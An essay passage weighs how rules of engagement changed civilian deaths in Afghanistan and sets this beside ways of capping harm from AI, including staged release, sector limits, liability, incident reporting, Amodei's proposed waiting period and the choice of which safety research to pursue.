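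Other things changed at about the same time. ISAF had issued weaker directives since 2007, and UNAMA credited clearer command structures as well as the directive. Tens of thousands of new troops also arrived, and having more troops on the ground may have made it easier to identify targets. UNAMA began using a new database in January 2009, which makes the comparison with 2008 less certain. New weapons are an unlikely explanation because, according to Sewall, a 500-pound bomb designed to reduce blast and fragments didn't reach Afghanistan until 2011. The evidence favors the restrictions and the commander's emphasis on them, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

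Civilian deaths in Afghanistan after the United States loosened its rules of engagement support the same conclusion. American and allied air strikes killed 154 civilians in 2017, 393 in 2018 and 546 in 2019, according to Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose*. Air Force counts of about 4,400, 7,400 and 7,400 weapons for those years imply that deaths per 1,000 weapons rose from 35 to 53 to 74. Bombing increased and each weapon killed more civilians on average, though nobody had made the bombs less accurate. However, the military called the study behind this argument "one-sided," AFP reported, and the United States was also withdrawing ground troops in those years.

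### What the restrictions cost

Many soldiers thought the directive traded their lives for those of civilians. Felter and Shapiro describe a platoon of US Army Rangers that took fire from a two-story compound with walls too thick for the Rangers' weapons to penetrate. One Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon requested a missile strike from a helicopter, but commanders refused and ordered the platoon to withdraw.

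American deaths in Afghanistan rose from 155 in 2008 to 499 in 2010, according to the website iCasualties. But the number of American troops also roughly tripled, and many of the new troops went to Taliban strongholds. *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (Kolenda, 2016) reports that the rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive. That comparison skips 2009 and 2010, when the restrictions were new and the rate spiked. A joint study directed by Sewall also found that protecting civilians had not compromised the troops or the mission. Neither Kolenda nor Sewall is a neutral judge, and Kolenda had advised three ISAF commanders and helped develop the reforms. Their conclusion is plausible for the force as a whole, but some soldiers may still have died because help didn't come.

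General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, tried to fix this without giving up the restraint. He barred lower-ranking commanders from adding their own restrictions without his approval, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*. He also required troops to confirm that no civilians were present before an air or artillery strike, except in self-defense. In the year after his revision, American deaths per soldier in ground fighting fell by 26 percent, by Kolenda's figures, while ISAF continued to kill fewer civilians.

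Afghan civilian deaths from all causes rose from 2,118 in 2008 to 2,777 in 2010, and insurgents caused three quarters of the 2010 deaths. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, and so probably contributed to the increase. UN Tribune's *Afghan Civilian Casualties Hit Record Levels in 2014* quotes UNAMA as saying that reduced air support for Afghan troops gave the Taliban more chances to launch large ground attacks that year. A rule can therefore reduce the harm done by one side's aircraft and still leave total harm in the war higher.

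### The civilian-harm plan of 2022

The military was slow to turn what it had learned in Afghanistan into permanent rules. Sewall writes that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for reducing civilian harm once a war stopped making headlines. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs set up a working group on the subject in 2009, but it disbanded in 2013.

In August 2022, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan created a center to study civilian harm, placed specialists in military commands, and called for a common system for recording deaths and learning from them. It set no limit on the number of deaths, and helped limit total harm mainly by making someone responsible for counting it.

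In early 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the center and the policy office that ran the plan. Congress had written the center into law, so officials could cut its work more easily than abolish it. The administration also relaxed limits on air strikes outside conventional war zones. Commanders kept the accurate bombs that make city strikes possible but lost some of the people whose job was to question those strikes. Nobody has yet measured how the cuts affected civilian deaths.

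### Limits for AI

A staged release limits exposure while developers gather evidence. Suppose a model handles a million tasks without a serious failure. Its developer can then be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per million. At that rate, expanding to 10 million similar tasks could lead to 30 serious failures, while expanding to 2 million could lead to 6 and give the developer a chance to stop. The stages protect people only if the developer would stop, and they provide little evidence about failures that appear in new kinds of work.

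Limits on sectors and autonomy deal with that problem. A company might let an agent draft payments but not send them, however good its drafting record. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts stricter duties on others, such as hiring. Evidence that a system is safe in one setting then doesn't automatically allow its use in another. The drawback is that regulators have to guess which settings are dangerous, and they may keep a useful system out of a hospital for years because nobody revisits the rule.

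Liability grows automatically with use. A robotaxi company that drives ten times as far at the same crash rate can expect about ten times the claims. Liability is a weaker limit on harm from chatbots, because a court has to decide whether the conversation caused the harm, and it is weakest for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer.

A cap or a tightening standard can't work without reporting, though reporting doesn't limit harm directly. A 2025 California law required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. To show total harm, a company would also have to publish the number of uses and serious failures in each setting. Otherwise it can announce that failures per use halved in a year when use quadrupled and total failures doubled.

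### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

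The military's casualty forecasts illustrate the case for outside testing. Major General Charles Dunlap, a former Air Force lawyer, described the process to Sewall as "a kabuki dance." If planners expected 31 deaths and the cut-off was 30, they could adjust their assumptions until the number came out lower. An AI company that tests its own model before a profitable release faces a similar temptation.

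The waiting period covers use inside the company, which most release gates miss. It also delays the response to a safety improvement, so people keep more of the benefit in the meantime. But it slows the company without limiting total harm. If a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days and the wait adds its full length to each cycle, the company will produce 25 to 33 percent fewer such models over the same period. After each wait, it can use the new model as widely as it likes unless the government steps in.

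David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. The objection has some force, because Amodei's company would be subject to the law and could help shape the tests, and large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. But it doesn't explain the waiting period as well, which hurts the leading company most by giving rivals time to catch up. A law that exempted smaller developers and kept companies from choosing their own evaluators would answer much of the objection, though foreign competitors could still use the 60 to 90 days to catch up.

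Delay also postpones the benefits of useful systems. Suppose a medical AI would prevent 20 deaths a month and cause 2. Holding it back for three months would result in 54 more deaths on balance. If the danger is a failure that would kill 1,000 people, the delay reduces expected deaths only if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than 5.4 percentage points. For a failure that could kill a million people, a reduction of about 0.005 percentage points would be enough. Amodei's waiting period wouldn't by itself keep a finished medical system from patients, but it could delay a better successor.

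### Choosing safety work

People who do safety research usually can't impose a cap, but they can choose work that is less likely to be offset by riskier or wider deployment. The models of risk compensation support work on protecting systems that companies will deploy anyway. A better filter for a chatbot that already has a billion users gives its developer little new reason to expand, while a technique that mainly makes a withheld model safe enough to release gives its developer a strong reason to do so. Modeling Cooperation similarly finds that when companies compete, a safety improvement reduces risk if it doesn't carry over to higher levels of performance.

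In that model, improving only the leading company's safety can also reduce risk. So can helping the company that lags behind, if the leader is already at its performance limit. But it is hard to help only one company, because researchers usually publish their methods and every company can read them.

If a company believes a safety method removes 80 percent of the danger when it removes only 20 percent, the company may expand deployment far too much. Researchers can reduce that risk by testing how their own methods fail and publishing the results. Tests that reveal a dangerous ability are even less likely to encourage overexpansion, since they give a company a reason to hold back.

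There is a serious argument against following this advice too closely. The most capable systems may also be the most dangerous, and somebody has to work out how to make them safe before a less careful company deploys one. Work on today's chatbots may replace work their developers would have paid for themselves. The advice is most useful when companies are holding back a stronger model. If they would release it regardless, it is one of the systems sure to be deployed, and making it safer is some of the most valuable work available.
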